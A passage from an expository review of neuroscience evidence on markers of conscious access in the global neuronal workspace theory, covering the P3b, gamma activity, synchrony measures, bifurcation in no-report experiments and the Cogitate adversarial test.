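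Combining the accounts does not explain why plainly visible but irrelevant stimuli produce little or no P3b. If awareness always requires evidence to reach a bound, evidence about irrelevant shapes must reach one too. The wave may be too short to detect, as a brief ignition might be. For example, a drift of 20 per second reaches a bound of 1 in 50 ms, and the total might then leak away just as fast. Alternatively, the brain may accumulate evidence separately for seeing a shape and for answering questions about it, with the P3b mostly reflecting the second process. Access could then still be a kind of decision, but the P3b would be a poor marker of it.

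An experiment could test the second possibility by asking a hard question about a plainly visible stimulus, so that people see it well before they know the answer. On some trials they would report when they first saw the stimulus, and on others when they reached their answer. If the P3b builds up towards the time they reach their answer, with no separate wave around the time they first see the stimulus, it tracks the decision about the stimulus rather than access to it.

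## Late gamma activity and synchrony between distant brain areas

Besides the P3b, Dehaene's 2014 list includes two markers of brain rhythms: a late increase in gamma activity, and synchrony between distant areas. People often treat these as one marker, partly because of the "40 Hz hypothesis", which says that synchronised gamma oscillations bind scattered neural activity into a conscious percept. *Oscillatory Correlates of Visual Consciousness* credits this hypothesis with helping to revive the scientific study of consciousness. *Rhythms of Consciousness* proposed that the neural populations that join a large gamma-synchronous group at a given moment define what a person is conscious of.

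Gamma power is the strength of gamma activity at one site, while synchrony is a stable timing relation between activity at two sites. Two areas can both show strong gamma activity without being synchronized, and weak oscillations can be perfectly synchronized. Synchrony can also occur outside the gamma band, and experiments have linked awareness to synchrony at frequencies as low as 1–8 Hz.

### How to measure synchrony

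The phase of an oscillation is its position in the cycle, such as a peak or a trough. To measure synchrony, researchers calculate the difference in phase between two sites on each trial, θₙ, and treat it as an arrow of length 1 that points in the direction θₙ. The phase-locking value (PLV) is the length of the average arrow over *N* trials:

PLV = | (1/*N*) Σ exp(*i*θₙ) |

The phase-locking value (PLV) is 1 if the phase difference between two sites is the same on every trial, even if one site always lags behind the other. If the differences vary randomly across trials, the PLV is close to 0.

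They never cancel exactly, though, and fewer trials leave a longer average arrow. For two unrelated sites, the PLV averages about 0.18 with 25 trials and 0.09 with 100. If someone missed 25 stimuli and saw 100, the missed stimuli would therefore seem to produce more synchrony. Pairwise phase consistency (PPC) corrects this by averaging the cosine of the difference between θ on one trial and θ on another, over all pairs of trials. This is equivalent to

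PPC = (*N* × PLV² − 1) / (*N* − 1)

A phase-locking value (PLV) of 0.2 gives a pairwise phase consistency (PPC) of 0 with 25 trials, as expected by chance, but 0.03 with 100 trials. Another option is to subtract the prestimulus PLV, which has roughly the same bias.

Neither measure shows which site influences the other. Granger causality addresses this by testing whether the recent past of site B improves a prediction of the voltage at site A based on A's own recent past. If it does, B "Granger-causes" A. Despite the name, this does not establish that B influences A, because a third area that sends signals to B and then, slightly later, to A would produce the same result.

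In scalp recordings, electrodes can also appear synchronised when only one brain area is active, because a single source reaches many electrodes at once. Weighted symbolic mutual information (wSMI) is an EEG measure designed to discount such shared signals. With electrodes inside the brain, researchers can subtract one contact's signal from its neighbour's, which removes most of the signal from distant sources.

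### Masked and visible words in ten patients

The most complete comparison of these measures is *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, which Raphaël Gaillard, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues published in 2009. Ten epilepsy patients saw words for 29 ms, just after a string of hash signs. On some trials, a string of ampersands followed and hid the word. Patients judged whether each word was threatening. They did well with visible words but no better than chance with masked ones. A third of the trials contained no word, which let the researchers subtract the response to the masks.

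Gaillard and colleagues derived four predictions from GNWT. Masked and visible words should produce similar activity at first. Between 200 and 500 ms the responses should diverge, with only visible words producing sustained activity. Frontal and parietal areas should respond especially strongly to visible words. During the late period, distant sites should communicate more in both directions. The theory did not specify a frequency for this communication. Its simulations had produced gamma oscillations, but only because of the conduction delays the modellers had chosen, so Gaillard and colleagues described their analysis of oscillations as exploratory.

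The results, from 176 recording sites, mostly fit the predictions:

| Measure | Masked words | Visible words |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage | Changed at 24% of sites, for 60 ms on average | Changed at 69% of sites, for 378 ms on average |
| High gamma power (50–100 Hz) | Rose until about 300 ms | Rose further and stayed high until at least 500 ms |
| Phase synchrony | No overall increase | Rose at 13–30 Hz, from 300 to 500 ms |
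| Granger causality | No significant increase | Rose from 200 ms, mostly after 300 ms |

The voltages for masked and visible words diverged at 215 ms in the occipital lobe, 275 ms in the temporal lobe and 347 ms in the frontal lobe. Visible words changed the voltage at 18 of the 19 frontal sites, while masked words changed it at only six. These results look like a broadcast reaching the front of the brain, but the frontal sites came from two patients, and none was in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

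Gamma power rose without a detectable increase in gamma synchrony. Synchrony appeared instead in the beta band, where power fell. Gaillard and colleagues suggest conduction delays as the likely reason for the lack of detectable gamma synchrony. Signals take roughly 5 to 15 ms to travel between distant areas. If the delay varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 5 ms, two sites that would otherwise be perfectly in step would have a phase-locking value (PLV) of 0.82 at 20 Hz, 0.45 at 40 Hz and 0.04 at 80 Hz. Distant areas could therefore communicate without producing measurable gamma synchrony.

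Two results were unexpected. About a quarter of the voltage changes caused by masked words were still present 600–700 ms after the word, although the theory predicted that unconscious activity would fade quickly. Between 200 and 300 ms, masked words also shifted the balance of Granger causality towards influence running from the front of the brain to the back. Gaillard and colleagues suggest that patients were trying hard to identify the hidden word. If so, attention can change the direction of influence between areas without making a stimulus conscious.

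The evidence for long-distance synchrony is weaker than one would expect from its *p*-value of less than 10⁻¹⁰, because the statistical test treated 1,283 pairs of sites as independent, although each site belonged to many pairs and all came from ten people. Few patients had electrodes at both the front and the back of the brain, so the study could not test the connection that matters most to GNWT. The best evidence over long distances came from 72 pairs with one site in each hemisphere. Beta synchrony within these pairs rose after visible words (*p* = 0.015, uncorrected) and fell after masked ones.

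Gaillard and colleagues also acknowledge that the visible and masked displays differed physically, and that patients could do the task only when they saw the word. The late activity might therefore reflect judging whether a word such as "danger" is threatening. They conclude that no single measure is unique to conscious perception, since masked words also produced voltage changes, gamma activity and a little local beta synchrony. In their view, the distinguishing sign is that several measures rise together after 300 ms and stay high.

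### Three experiments, three frequency bands

Melloni, Molina and colleagues (2007), in *Synchronization of Neural Activity across Cortical Areas Correlates with Conscious Perception*, found synchrony much earlier. They showed fifteen people a word for 33 ms between two masks, then asked them to compare it with another word about half a second later. The brightness of the masks determined whether the first word was visible. Participants were correct on 94.5 percent of trials with visible words and 52.2 percent with invisible ones (chance was 50 percent). In a separate experiment, an invisible word with a related meaning still sped up responses to a visible word by 15 ms.

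Responses to visible and invisible words first differed between 80 and 130 ms, when synchrony at 50–57 Hz across the scalp was greater for visible words. Gamma power and average voltage did not differ at that point. Visible words also produced a larger P300 later. Melloni and colleagues propose that the brief early synchrony gives a word access to consciousness and triggers the later events. This would make the P3b, and perhaps ignition, a consequence of access.

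The evidence for this is weak. The difference in synchrony was barely significant (*p* = 0.044), and the researchers had used the same data to choose which time and frequency to test. Subtracting the response to the masks alone also doesn't remove any effect a brighter mask has on the visual processing of the word, so the early synchrony could be a prerequisite for seeing the word.

Still, the 2009 study does not refute Melloni and colleagues, because it could easily have missed such a brief event. It measured phase over 320 ms windows, which would dilute a 50 ms burst, and averaged synchrony from 50 to 100 Hz, which would dilute an effect limited to 50–57 Hz.

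Other experiments also differ on which frequency band is involved. Gaillard and colleagues cite an MEG study by Gross and colleagues in which beta synchrony between frontal and parietal areas was the main correlate of seeing a target during the attentional blink. *Dynamic large-scale network synchronization from perception to action* instead reports a difference between detected and undetected stimuli in the gamma band, where synchrony fell below its resting level when people failed to detect a stimulus.

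A more recent intracranial experiment found synchrony at even lower frequencies. Fang, Dang and colleagues (2024), in *The involvement of the human prefrontal cortex*, recorded from six patients at 901 sites, 245 of them in prefrontal cortex. A faint grating appeared for 50 ms, and patients later moved their eyes left or right to report whether they had seen it. The correct direction depended on a colour that appeared 650 ms after the grating, so patients could not prepare the eye movement before then. From about 200 ms, seen gratings increased the PLV at 1–8 Hz, both within prefrontal cortex and between it and other areas, including the parietal cortex and the thalamus.

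| Study | Recording | Frequency of the synchrony | Time after the stimulus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melloni and colleagues | Scalp | 50–57 Hz | 80–130 ms |
| Gaillard and colleagues | Inside the brain | 13–30 Hz | 300–500 ms |
| Fang and colleagues | Inside the brain | 1–8 Hz | About 200 ms to beyond 600 ms |

The slow synchrony may not involve oscillations. One cycle at 1–8 Hz lasts between 125 ms and one second, so a single slow wave that starts at two sites at about the same time can look like synchrony. Seen gratings did produce larger voltage changes from 200–300 ms.

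These three frequency bands do not overlap. If synchrony in any band at any time counts as support, a study that examines enough bands and time windows will probably find some. Researchers therefore need to specify the band and the time window in advance, as the Cogitate Consortium set out to do in its preregistered test of GNWT.

### Local gamma and the strength of the stimulus

Local gamma activity also has difficulties as a marker of conscious access. Fisch, Privman and colleagues (2009), in *Neural "Ignition"*, recorded from the surface of the brain in epilepsy patients who tried to recognise masked pictures. In visual areas that responded to a particular category, often faces, activity at 30–70 Hz was much stronger when patients recognised the picture. The increase began 150–200 ms after the picture appeared and outlasted it. The researchers attribute the increase to a rapid build-up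 of signals circulating between neurons, which they consider critical for conscious recognition. They call it "ignition", but it occurred within the visual cortex, whereas ignition in GNWT must involve the wider workspace network.

Stronger gamma could also mean that the brain had received better information about the picture on those trials. In their July 2026 review of intracranial research, Stockart and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment that distinguished between these explanations. The researchers made degraded pictures easier to see either by degrading them less or by showing patients the clear version beforehand. Both methods increased how often patients reported seeing the picture, so both should have increased gamma activity if it reflected seeing. Less degradation changed high gamma activity at six of the seven relevant sites in visual cortex, but earlier exposure changed it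 at none.

This is strong evidence that local gamma follows the stimulus, provided that earlier exposure changed what patients saw. Stockart and colleagues point out that the exposure may only have made patients more willing to say they had seen something. They also describe a result that favours Fisch and colleagues. In five patients who rated how clearly they saw hidden faces, high gamma in the fusiform gyrus, a visual area that responds to faces, followed the ratings more closely than it followed the strength of the image.

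In another experiment from the review, high gamma activity instead rose when a ring was invisible and fell when it was visible, including in the fusiform gyrus and parts of the frontal lobe. Nine patients were shown the ring, whose visibility depended on the contrast of the ring before it. They did not have to report whether they could see it at that moment, only when it finally disappeared two seconds later. Stockart and colleagues suggest that the ring's absence became important because the patients were waiting for it to disappear. High gamma would then reflect an event's importance to the task at least as much as its visibility.

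### Irrelevant shapes and tiny eye movements

The three-phase experiment with squares that people had no reason to notice also suggests that late gamma activity depends on task relevance rather than awareness. In *Gamma band activity and the P3 reflect post-perceptual processes, not visual awareness*, Pitts, Padwal and colleagues (2014) reanalysed the EEG of the experiment's 32 participants. They compared 30–40 Hz gamma power over the back of the head 360–440 ms after squares and after random line patterns. Squares significantly increased gamma power only in phase 3, when shape was relevant, and not in phase 2, when everyone already knew about them. Pitts and colleagues ran two more experiments, one of which equalised spatial attention, and again found no gamma response to irrelevant shapes.

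This is evidence against scalp gamma at 30–40 Hz as a marker of awareness, but it is weaker evidence against the high gamma that electrodes record inside the brain, because high gamma barely reaches the scalp.

Gamma activity recorded at the scalp may not come from the brain. Yuval-Greenberg and colleagues showed in 2008 that a widely studied burst of gamma activity, about 200–300 ms after a picture appears, comes largely from microsaccades, the tiny involuntary eye movements that people make while looking at a fixed point. With each movement, the eye muscles produce an electrical spike so brief that it contains many frequencies, including the gamma band. People make fewer of these movements just after a picture appears and more a moment later, so the spikes cluster in time, and averaging over trials turns them into what looks like a gamma response to the picture.

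The artefact can be mistaken for a marker of awareness if people move their eyes differently after stimuli they see or care about. Pitts and colleagues discarded trials with eye movements, but the usual methods often miss movements this small, so some of the gamma in phase 3 might have come from the eyes. The early synchrony that Melloni and colleagues found is harder to explain this way, because it came before the usual burst and gamma power did not differ at that time.

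### Recordings inside the brain without a report

Electrodes inside the brain largely avoid the eye-movement problem, so they provide the best remaining evidence about gamma. Stockart and colleagues showed 29 patients faint faces. In one condition, the patients pressed a button for each face they saw, and the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish seen from unseen faces by high gamma activity. They then applied the classifier to a condition without reports, in which the faces were slightly weaker or slightly stronger. High gamma in the ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, still distinguished the weaker faces from the stronger ones, but activity in parietal and frontal cortex did not.

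Gamma in the visual cortex is therefore more than a by-product of reporting. But when people made no reports, the classifier was distinguishing stronger faces from weaker ones, and the experiment with degraded pictures suggests that gamma in this region follows the strength of the stimulus regardless of what people see. Stockart and colleagues accept that this activity might be a precursor of conscious perception.

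The frontal result matters more for GNWT, and it remains uncertain. Fang and colleagues found that high gamma in prefrontal cortex differed between seen and unseen gratings from about 230 ms, before patients could plan an eye movement. But patients knew they would have to report, and Fang and colleagues concede that planning to report seeing something may differ from planning to report seeing nothing. The lack of a frontal signal in the no-report experiment is not decisive either because, as Stockart and colleagues note, large electrodes may miss a signal carried by a few scattered neurons.

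A study of touch gives some support for activity beyond the visual system. In 30 patients who received weak electrical pulses to a nerve in the arm, high gamma activity in parietal and motor areas varied with the strength of the pulse, whether or not the patients had to report it. But without a report, this activity too may have reflected the stimulus rather than what the patients felt.

There is less evidence on synchrony. In the July 2026 review, none of the intracranial studies that compared connectivity for seen and unseen stimuli included a no-report condition, so Stockart and colleagues consider it unclear whether the changes in connectivity reflect perception or what follows it. They also say that nobody knows how the visual areas that respond to seen stimuli interact with frontal and parietal areas. One study of five patients found that activity in the thalamus drove activity in the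 lateral prefrontal cortex when people saw faint gratings, which is consistent with GNWT, but those patients also had to report what they saw. A better test would need to record from both visual and prefrontal cortex in the same patients, set the frequency band and time window beforehand, and use stimuli that patients sometimes see and have no reason to report.

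## All-or-none brain responses without a report

Workspace theorists now rely less on the P3b than on ignition itself. If ignition makes a stimulus conscious, it should occur whether or not the subject has to report it. Because ignition is all-or-none, researchers look for a bifurcation, in which responses to the same near-threshold stimulus split into a high group and a low group.

### Two models of ignition

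Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, used a four-level network like the one from 2003, with two competing groups of neurons at each level. An isolated patch of this cortex fired only for about as long as the stimulus lasted. Once long-range connections joined the levels, a long enough stimulus set off 200–300 ms of activity at every level. A very alert network needed a stimulus of only 5 ms, while a drowsier one needed more than 30 ms. Below a certain alertness, no stimulus caused ignition.

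The researchers then presented the same 15 ms stimulus 100 times to a moderately alert network. On most trials, the neurons fired a first burst as the signal travelled up through the levels. A second burst, which came from signals travelling back down, was strong and prolonged on some trials and missing on others, so the firing rates formed two groups. The second burst disappeared in a network without top-down connections. Ignition was more likely when the stimulus arrived when the neurons' background rhythm had brought them closer to firing.

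The network also ignited spontaneously, and a stimulus that arrived during one of these ignitions produced only the first burst. Dehaene and Changeux suggest this could explain inattentional blindness, because the workspace of a person absorbed in thought is already occupied.

Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues, including Dehaene, built a much more realistic model in *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access* (2025). It has 40 areas of macaque cortex, joined by connections that anatomists had measured. When the researchers stimulated the model's primary visual cortex (V1) for 50 ms, activity there rose roughly in proportion to the strength of the stimulus and then died away. But in many frontal and parietal areas, neurons reached about 40 spikes per second on some trials and fell back almost to their resting rate on others.

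A simplified, single-area version of the model shows how this happens. At rest, the area has two stable levels of excitation, near 0 and near 0.5, with a tipping point at about 0.2. A stimulus temporarily removes the low stable level, so excitation climbs towards the high one, at a speed that varies with random noise. When the stimulus ends, the low level and the tipping point return. If excitation has passed 0.2 by then, it keeps rising. Otherwise, it falls back. A stronger stimulus pushes excitation up faster, which makes ignition more likely.

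The full model behaved realistically only when fast AMPA receptors carried most of the signal forward through the cortex, while slower NMDA receptors contributed more to feedback. The model therefore predicts that NMDA receptors make up a smaller share of the total in higher areas than in sensory ones. Receptor measurements from macaques showed the predicted decline (*r* = −0.81). Anatomists had already found a similar decline in humans, which makes the prediction less surprising, but the match still supports the model as an account of how cortical activity could become all-or-none.

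Klatzmann and colleagues' model does not show that all-or-none activity makes a stimulus conscious. They counted a stimulus as detected if it produced sustained firing in one prefrontal area, so no stimulus could count as detected without prefrontal ignition. They also tuned the model so that this area would switch between two states, although about 16 other areas then did the same without separate tuning. They accept that their mechanism could be right even if ignition turns out not to be a marker of conscious access.

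The two models also differ in how sensory cortex responds. In the 2005 model, responses split into two groups even in the lowest sensory area, whereas in the 2025 model V1 responds gradually. An experimenter who finds a split in sensory cortex could therefore cite the 2005 model to argue for ignition or the 2025 model to argue against it.

### Detecting two groups of trials

Since a graded response can also produce an S-shaped average, like the one for masked digits, the variation between trials is more informative. Suppose that a fraction *p* of trials belongs to the high group, that the two groups' averages differ by Δ, and that noise adds a variance of σ² within each group. The overall average then lies (1 − *p*)Δ below the high group and *p*Δ above the low group. Weighting the squares of these distances by the size of each group gives

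*p*(1 − *p*)²Δ² + (1 − *p*)*p*²Δ² = *p*(1 − *p*)Δ²

so the total variance is

Var = σ² + *p*(1 − *p*)Δ²

If the noise variance is 1 and the mean high and low responses differ by 4, the total variance is 5 when half the trials produce a high response, but only 2.44 when 10 or 90 percent do. A graded response with the same constant noise has a variance of 1 at every stimulus strength. If responses bifurcate, they should therefore vary most near the threshold and less for stimuli that people almost always or almost never perceive.

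The peak in variability can be hard to see in EEG. If the average responses of the two groups of trials differ by 5 microvolts and the background noise has a standard deviation of 10 microvolts, an even split between the groups raises the standard deviation only to 10.3. The distribution also has two separate peaks only if the difference is more than twice the standard deviation of the noise.

A graded response can also vary most near the threshold if its noise is not constant. For example, changes in attention may make the effective strength of a stimulus fluctuate between trials, with a standard deviation of τ. If the response has a slope of *f*′(*x*) at stimulus strength *x*, these fluctuations add roughly [*f*′(*x*)]²τ² to its variance. With τ = 1 and a noise variance of 1, a slope of 1.5 at the threshold and 0.5 elsewhere would give variances of 3.25 and 1.25. A peak in variability is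 therefore stronger evidence for bifurcation than an S-shaped average, but weaker evidence than single-trial responses that visibly fall into two groups.

### Vowels in noise

Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021), in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, used this reasoning to look for ignition with and without a task. Twenty participants heard one of two French vowels for 200 ms in continuous noise. The vowels had five levels of loudness relative to the noise, from −13 to −5 decibels (dB), and some trials contained only noise. The participants attended two sessions on different days, half doing them in one order and half in the other.

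In the active session, participants waited at least two seconds after each vowel, then identified it and rated how well they had heard it. In the passive session, they had no task involving the vowels. Between trials, they sometimes clicked when a green circle appeared, answered a quiz question, or said what was on their mind.

The active session gave strong evidence of bifurcation. Ratings of vowels near the threshold clustered around "not heard" and in the upper half of the scale, and every participant's ratings varied most at intermediate loudness. The EEG showed the same peak in variability, but only from about 250 ms. Before then, variability stayed flat or rose steadily with loudness, even though the average response was already S-shaped.

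The researchers trained a classifier on the signals from all 64 electrodes to tell the loudest vowels from noise alone, then used its output to measure how strongly the brain responded on each trial. Near the threshold, these values formed two groups. The late response also depended less on loudness for unheard vowels than for heard ones, as one would expect if unheard vowels all left the brain in the same low state.

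Sergent and colleagues compared a two-state model of the trials with a graded model and a model in which loudness had no effect. For most of the period from 250 to 700 ms, the two-state model had a more than 95 percent probability of being the best model for more people than either alternative. The graded model did best before 250 ms and again after 700 ms. The two-state model also predicted which vowels participants would say they had heard, although the researchers had built it without using any reports. More than 75 percent of the time, it gave a heard vowel a higher probability of belonging to the high group than an unheard one.

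### What remained without a task

In the passive session, the P3b disappeared. At the top of the head, a negative voltage replaced the positive wave that had begun at about 250 ms. But the vowels still produced late activity that lasted until about 700 ms, with positive voltages on both sides of the head. From 300 ms, this activity again varied most at intermediate loudness. This peak in variability moved up to between −7 and −5 dB, a shift Sergent and colleagues attribute to participants paying less attention to the vowels.

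The researchers also trained classifiers on one session and tested them on the other. A classifier trained on the active session captured nearly all the late activity in the passive session, but one trained on the passive session missed much of the late activity in the active one. Sergent and colleagues conclude that the late wave in the active session has two parts that overlap in time. One part reflects conscious access and remains without a task, while the other is the P3b proper and reflects decisions.

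They therefore propose revising GNWT so that conscious access requires only a "global playground", a broad network of areas that share information and hold it for several hundred milliseconds with no particular purpose. When there is a task, decision-making areas join the network and the playground becomes a workspace. This proposal fits Dehaene's distinction between minimal access and prolonged conscious processing. The passive activity supplies the evidence that distinction lacked, provided that it really reflects access.

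To check this, the researchers used the trials in which they had asked participants what was on their mind. Participants answered "the sound" 19 percent of the time, and the EEG from 250 to 700 ms after the preceding vowel predicted this answer. However, the analysis combined all loudness levels, and participants gave this answer more often after louder vowels, so loudness may explain some of the prediction. Participants who answered "my thoughts" may also have heard the vowel two seconds earlier but stopped thinking about it by the time they were asked.

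The evidence for two groups of trials is weaker in the passive session than in the active one, since it comes mainly from the peak in variability. The peak was close to −5 dB, the loudest level played to half the participants. Only the other ten heard vowels at −3 dB, so few data show variability falling again above the threshold. But the result does not seem to depend on practice in the active session. People who did the passive session first showed the same late activity, as did seven others who did only the passive session. In another five people, high and low tones produced results similar to those for vowels.

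### Faces behind masks

In *Neural signatures of visual awareness independent of postperceptual processing*, Cohen, Dembski and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar response in vision. They showed faces for 8 ms and masked each one 17, 33, 50, 67 or 83 ms after it appeared. In the report condition, 25 participants said after each trial whether they had seen a face. They reported seeing 1, 4, 58, 89 and 95 percent of the faces at the five delays. In the no-report condition, they watched for green rings in the same place as the faces.

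Before collecting these data, the researchers registered four criteria for a wave that tracks awareness. Its amplitude should increase significantly from 33 to 50 ms and from 50 to 67 ms, but change little between the two shortest delays or between the two longest. They had chosen the time windows and electrodes for the P1, N2 and P3b using data from a separate group of 15 people, and added the VAN later.

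| Wave | Time after the face | Without report | With report |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 100–140 ms | Grew up to the 50 ms delay | Grew up to the 50 ms delay |
| VAN | 140–200 ms | Grew up to the 50 ms delay | Grew up to 67 ms, then shrank |
| N2 | 250–290 ms | Met all four criteria | Did not follow visibility |
| P3b | 300–500 ms | Not detected | Grew from 33 ms to the longest delay |

The N2 here is a negative wave over the front and centre of the head, further forward than the VAN usually is. It was the only one of these waves to meet the criteria, and only when participants did not report the faces. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large P3b overlapped with the N2 in the report condition and hid it. To test this, they divided 40 participants, including the original 15, into those with larger and smaller P3bs. They found "hints" of the N2 pattern in people with smaller P3bs and none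 in the others. They devised this exploratory analysis after seeing the results and do not regard it as conclusive.

The VAN was larger at a delay of 33 ms than at 17 ms, although participants reported almost none of the faces at either delay. This counts against the VAN as a marker of awareness, at least in this time window. In the same window, the VAN is also hard to distinguish from a wave that faces produce even when people do not see them.

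The N2 is a promising candidate because the researchers tested a specific prediction on new participants. But two of their criteria require no change, and with 25 people they could easily have missed a small one. They also had to assume that participants saw the faces equally often in both conditions. Above all, the criteria use average amplitudes, which cannot show that a response is all-or-none.

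Cohen and colleagues therefore also examined variability between trials in the same 40 people. If seen and unseen faces produced two groups of responses, the extra variance at 50 ms should be about six times that at 33 ms and two and a half times that at 67 ms, given the reported visibility. Without reports, variability was slightly higher at 50 than at 33 ms around the time of the N2, but it did not differ significantly between 50 and 67 ms. With reports, there was no sign of the peak that Sergent and colleagues had found. The experiment supports an early wave that follows visibility, but provides little evidence of all-or-none responses.

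Both studies found relevant activity at about 250–300 ms, but they differ on how long it lasts. Sergent and colleagues found activity lasting until about 700 ms without a task. In Cohen and colleagues' study, the N2 lasted only 50–100 ms, and the more sustained activity they found with a classifier disappeared when participants did not report. They suggest that the N2 might reflect the global playground, but a playground that holds information for several hundred milliseconds should leave a longer trace. The difference could come from the senses involved or from the masks, which interrupt processing of the faces.

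### The N2 disappears with simpler images

The N2 did not appear in a follow-up from the same laboratory at Reed College, Opitz's (2025) bachelor's thesis *At the Threshold of Consciousness*. Opitz replaced the masked faces with striped patches in flickering visual noise, partly because subtracting the response to a mask is imprecise. Thirty participants watched for red dots while the patches appeared for 100 ms at five levels of contrast. The middle level was close to each person's threshold, the contrast at which they had reported seeing the patches about half the time.

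Neither the N2 nor the P3b appeared. The VAN, measured this time at 250–350 ms, was almost absent at the three lowest contrasts and much larger at the two highest, so it jumped one step above the expected threshold. In ten pilot participants who did report the patches, it rose on both sides of the threshold, as visibility did. Opitz suggests that people without a reason to look at the patches needed more contrast to see them, which resembles the shift that Sergent and colleagues found with vowels. If so, visibility can't safely be assumed to be the same with and without reports, and the same problem could affect the results with faces.

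Opitz then looked for an N2 in the published results of 20 no-report studies, and judged that eight showed one and nine did not. The N2 appeared in none of the five usable studies with simple shapes or colours, but in five of six with objects such as animals or houses. This informal comparison covered studies that differed in many ways, but it suggests that the N2 may reflect recognising what an image shows. If so, the N2 is not a general marker of conscious access, which should also appear when people see a plain striped patch.

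Another direct test of bifurcation with and without reports is under way at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Kasraeian and Samaha (2025) described the plan in a conference poster, *Investigating Bifurcation Dynamics and Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, but the poster's abstract gave no results.

### A switch without a broadcast

Even a well-established bifurcation would not show that the brain had broadcast anything. The simplified model by Klatzmann and colleagues has only one area, so it cannot broadcast, yet it still produces two groups of trials. In the 2005 model, an isolated patch of cortex could not sustain its own activity, but Dehaene and Changeux note that this depended on the parameters they chose. Experiments are needed to determine whether sensory areas can switch in this way by themselves.

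The passive vowel data leave this possibility open. Sergent and colleagues estimated that the late activity came from temporal, parietal and lower frontal areas, without the activity in motor planning areas found in the active session. They acknowledge that the apparent frontal activity could be a temporal lobe signal that their method mislocated. The pattern on the scalp also looks like activity confined to the temporal lobes, which contain the auditory cortex. They favor the explanation that a wider network was active, partly because sustained activity usually involves many areas. Local activity would fit theories that place awareness in sensory cortex at least as well as it would fit GNWT.

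Recordings from monkeys provide better evidence that prefrontal cortex is involved without a report. Kapoor and colleagues (2022) recorded from neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex during binocular rivalry and could tell from their firing which of two images a monkey was seeing, even though the monkey had not been trained to report it. Klatzmann and colleagues cite such recordings as a target for future versions of their model. The recordings show that information about what an animal sees reaches prefrontal cortex, which a purely sensory account has to explain. But the animal is always conscious of one image or the other during rivalry, so the recordings don't compare seeing with not seeing. The information could also reach prefrontal cortex gradually, and after the image has become conscious.

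### Attention and silent noticing

Attention could also split the trials into two groups before the stimulus arrives. Loud vowels might always produce a response of 4, faint ones might never produce any, and intermediate ones might produce a response of 4 only when the person happens to be listening. If people listened half the time, the responses to intermediate vowels would have exactly the variance that ignition predicts, but the all-or-none difference would come from whether the person was listening. Attention that only amplified every response would not have this effect, because responses to the loudest vowels would then vary most.

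Some evidence suggests that the starting state matters this much. In *Initial-state-dependent, robust, transient neural dynamics encode conscious visual perception*, Baria, Maniscalco and He (2017) found that slow brain activity follows one path when people see a stimulus and another when they do not. Small differences before the stimulus had little effect on the path, but large ones could switch the activity from one path to the other. GNWT allows for this, since attention and background activity help determine whether a stimulus ignites the workspace. But to show that the stimulus itself triggers an all-or-none response, researchers would need to find two groups of responses even among trials that began in nearly the same state.

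Silent noticing, the problem that Block raised, is harder to exclude. People may think "that was an A", but only when they hear the vowel, so these thoughts alone could split the trials into two groups. Cohen and colleagues accept that their no-report condition could not rule this out, although the N2 comes early enough to leave little time for such thoughts. The activity that Sergent and colleagues found lasts much longer. Their best evidence that it reflects awareness also comes from trials on which people said, at least two seconds after the vowel, that the sound was on their mind. People are most likely to have been thinking about what they had heard on those trials.

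## The preregistered test of prefrontal ignition and long-range synchrony

To test ignition and long-range synchrony, the Cogitate Consortium brought together proponents of GNWT, proponents of the rival integrated information theory (IIT) and researchers committed to neither. So that no one could choose afterwards which results counted, they agreed in advance on an experiment, each theory's predictions and what would count as a failure. Neutral laboratories then collected and analysed the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

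According to IIT, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself as a whole, beyond what its separate parts could do. IIT's proponents think this network lies mainly at the back of the brain, in occipital, parietal and temporal cortex. The two theories therefore differ most sharply over prefrontal cortex, and the consortium concentrated on that difference.

### Images that everyone could see

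All 256 participants did the same task, 120 of them during fMRI, 102 during MEG and 34 with electrodes inside the brain. They saw faces, objects, letters and "false fonts" (invented shapes that resemble letters), one at a time, for 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds. The images faced forwards or were turned to the left or right. Before each block, participants learned two targets, such as one particular face and one particular object, and they pressed a button when either appeared. In a block with those targets, other faces and objects were relevant to the task, while letters and false fonts were irrelevant. In other blocks, this was reversed. Orientation and duration never mattered to the task.

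In a separate experiment, a surprise memory test confirmed that people were conscious of the irrelevant images too. Since participants saw everything, the 2025 study had no unseen images for comparison, so it could not show that a marker is sufficient for awareness, or even that it correlates with awareness. It could show that a marker is not necessary, if the marker was missing when people looked at a large, clear image. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) also describes a planned second experiment, in which people playing a video game sometimes miss faces and objects in the background, but the 2025 study covers only the first.

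For fMRI and MEG, the researchers used a third of the data to settle the details of the analysis and then tested the remaining two thirds. Intracranial data were too scarce to divide. *No Support Beyond Reach* (2026), an analysis of such contests between theories, notes that researchers made some choices about datasets and analyses after they had begun inspecting data. This matters because much of the evidence about GNWT came from the intracranial recordings.

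### Category reached prefrontal cortex, but orientation mostly did not

If prefrontal cortex helps broadcast whatever a person is conscious of, its activity should reveal what the person is seeing, even when the task does not require it. GNWT could pass the test only if prefrontal activity revealed both the category of an image, for at least one pair of categories, and its orientation, for at least one category.

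The researchers trained classifiers on brain activity and tested them on new trials. For category, they trained the classifier on trials where the images were irrelevant and tested it on trials where they were relevant, or the other way round, so that it could not succeed by detecting the task. The approximate accuracies were:

| What the classifier had to identify | Recording | Back of the brain | Prefrontal cortex | Chance |
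|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face or object | Intracranial | Over 95% | 70% | 50% |
| Face or object | fMRI | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| Orientation of a face | Intracranial | 95% | Not detected | 33% |
| Orientation of a face | fMRI | 45% | Not detected | 33% |
| Orientation of a face | MEG | 75% | 35% | 33% |

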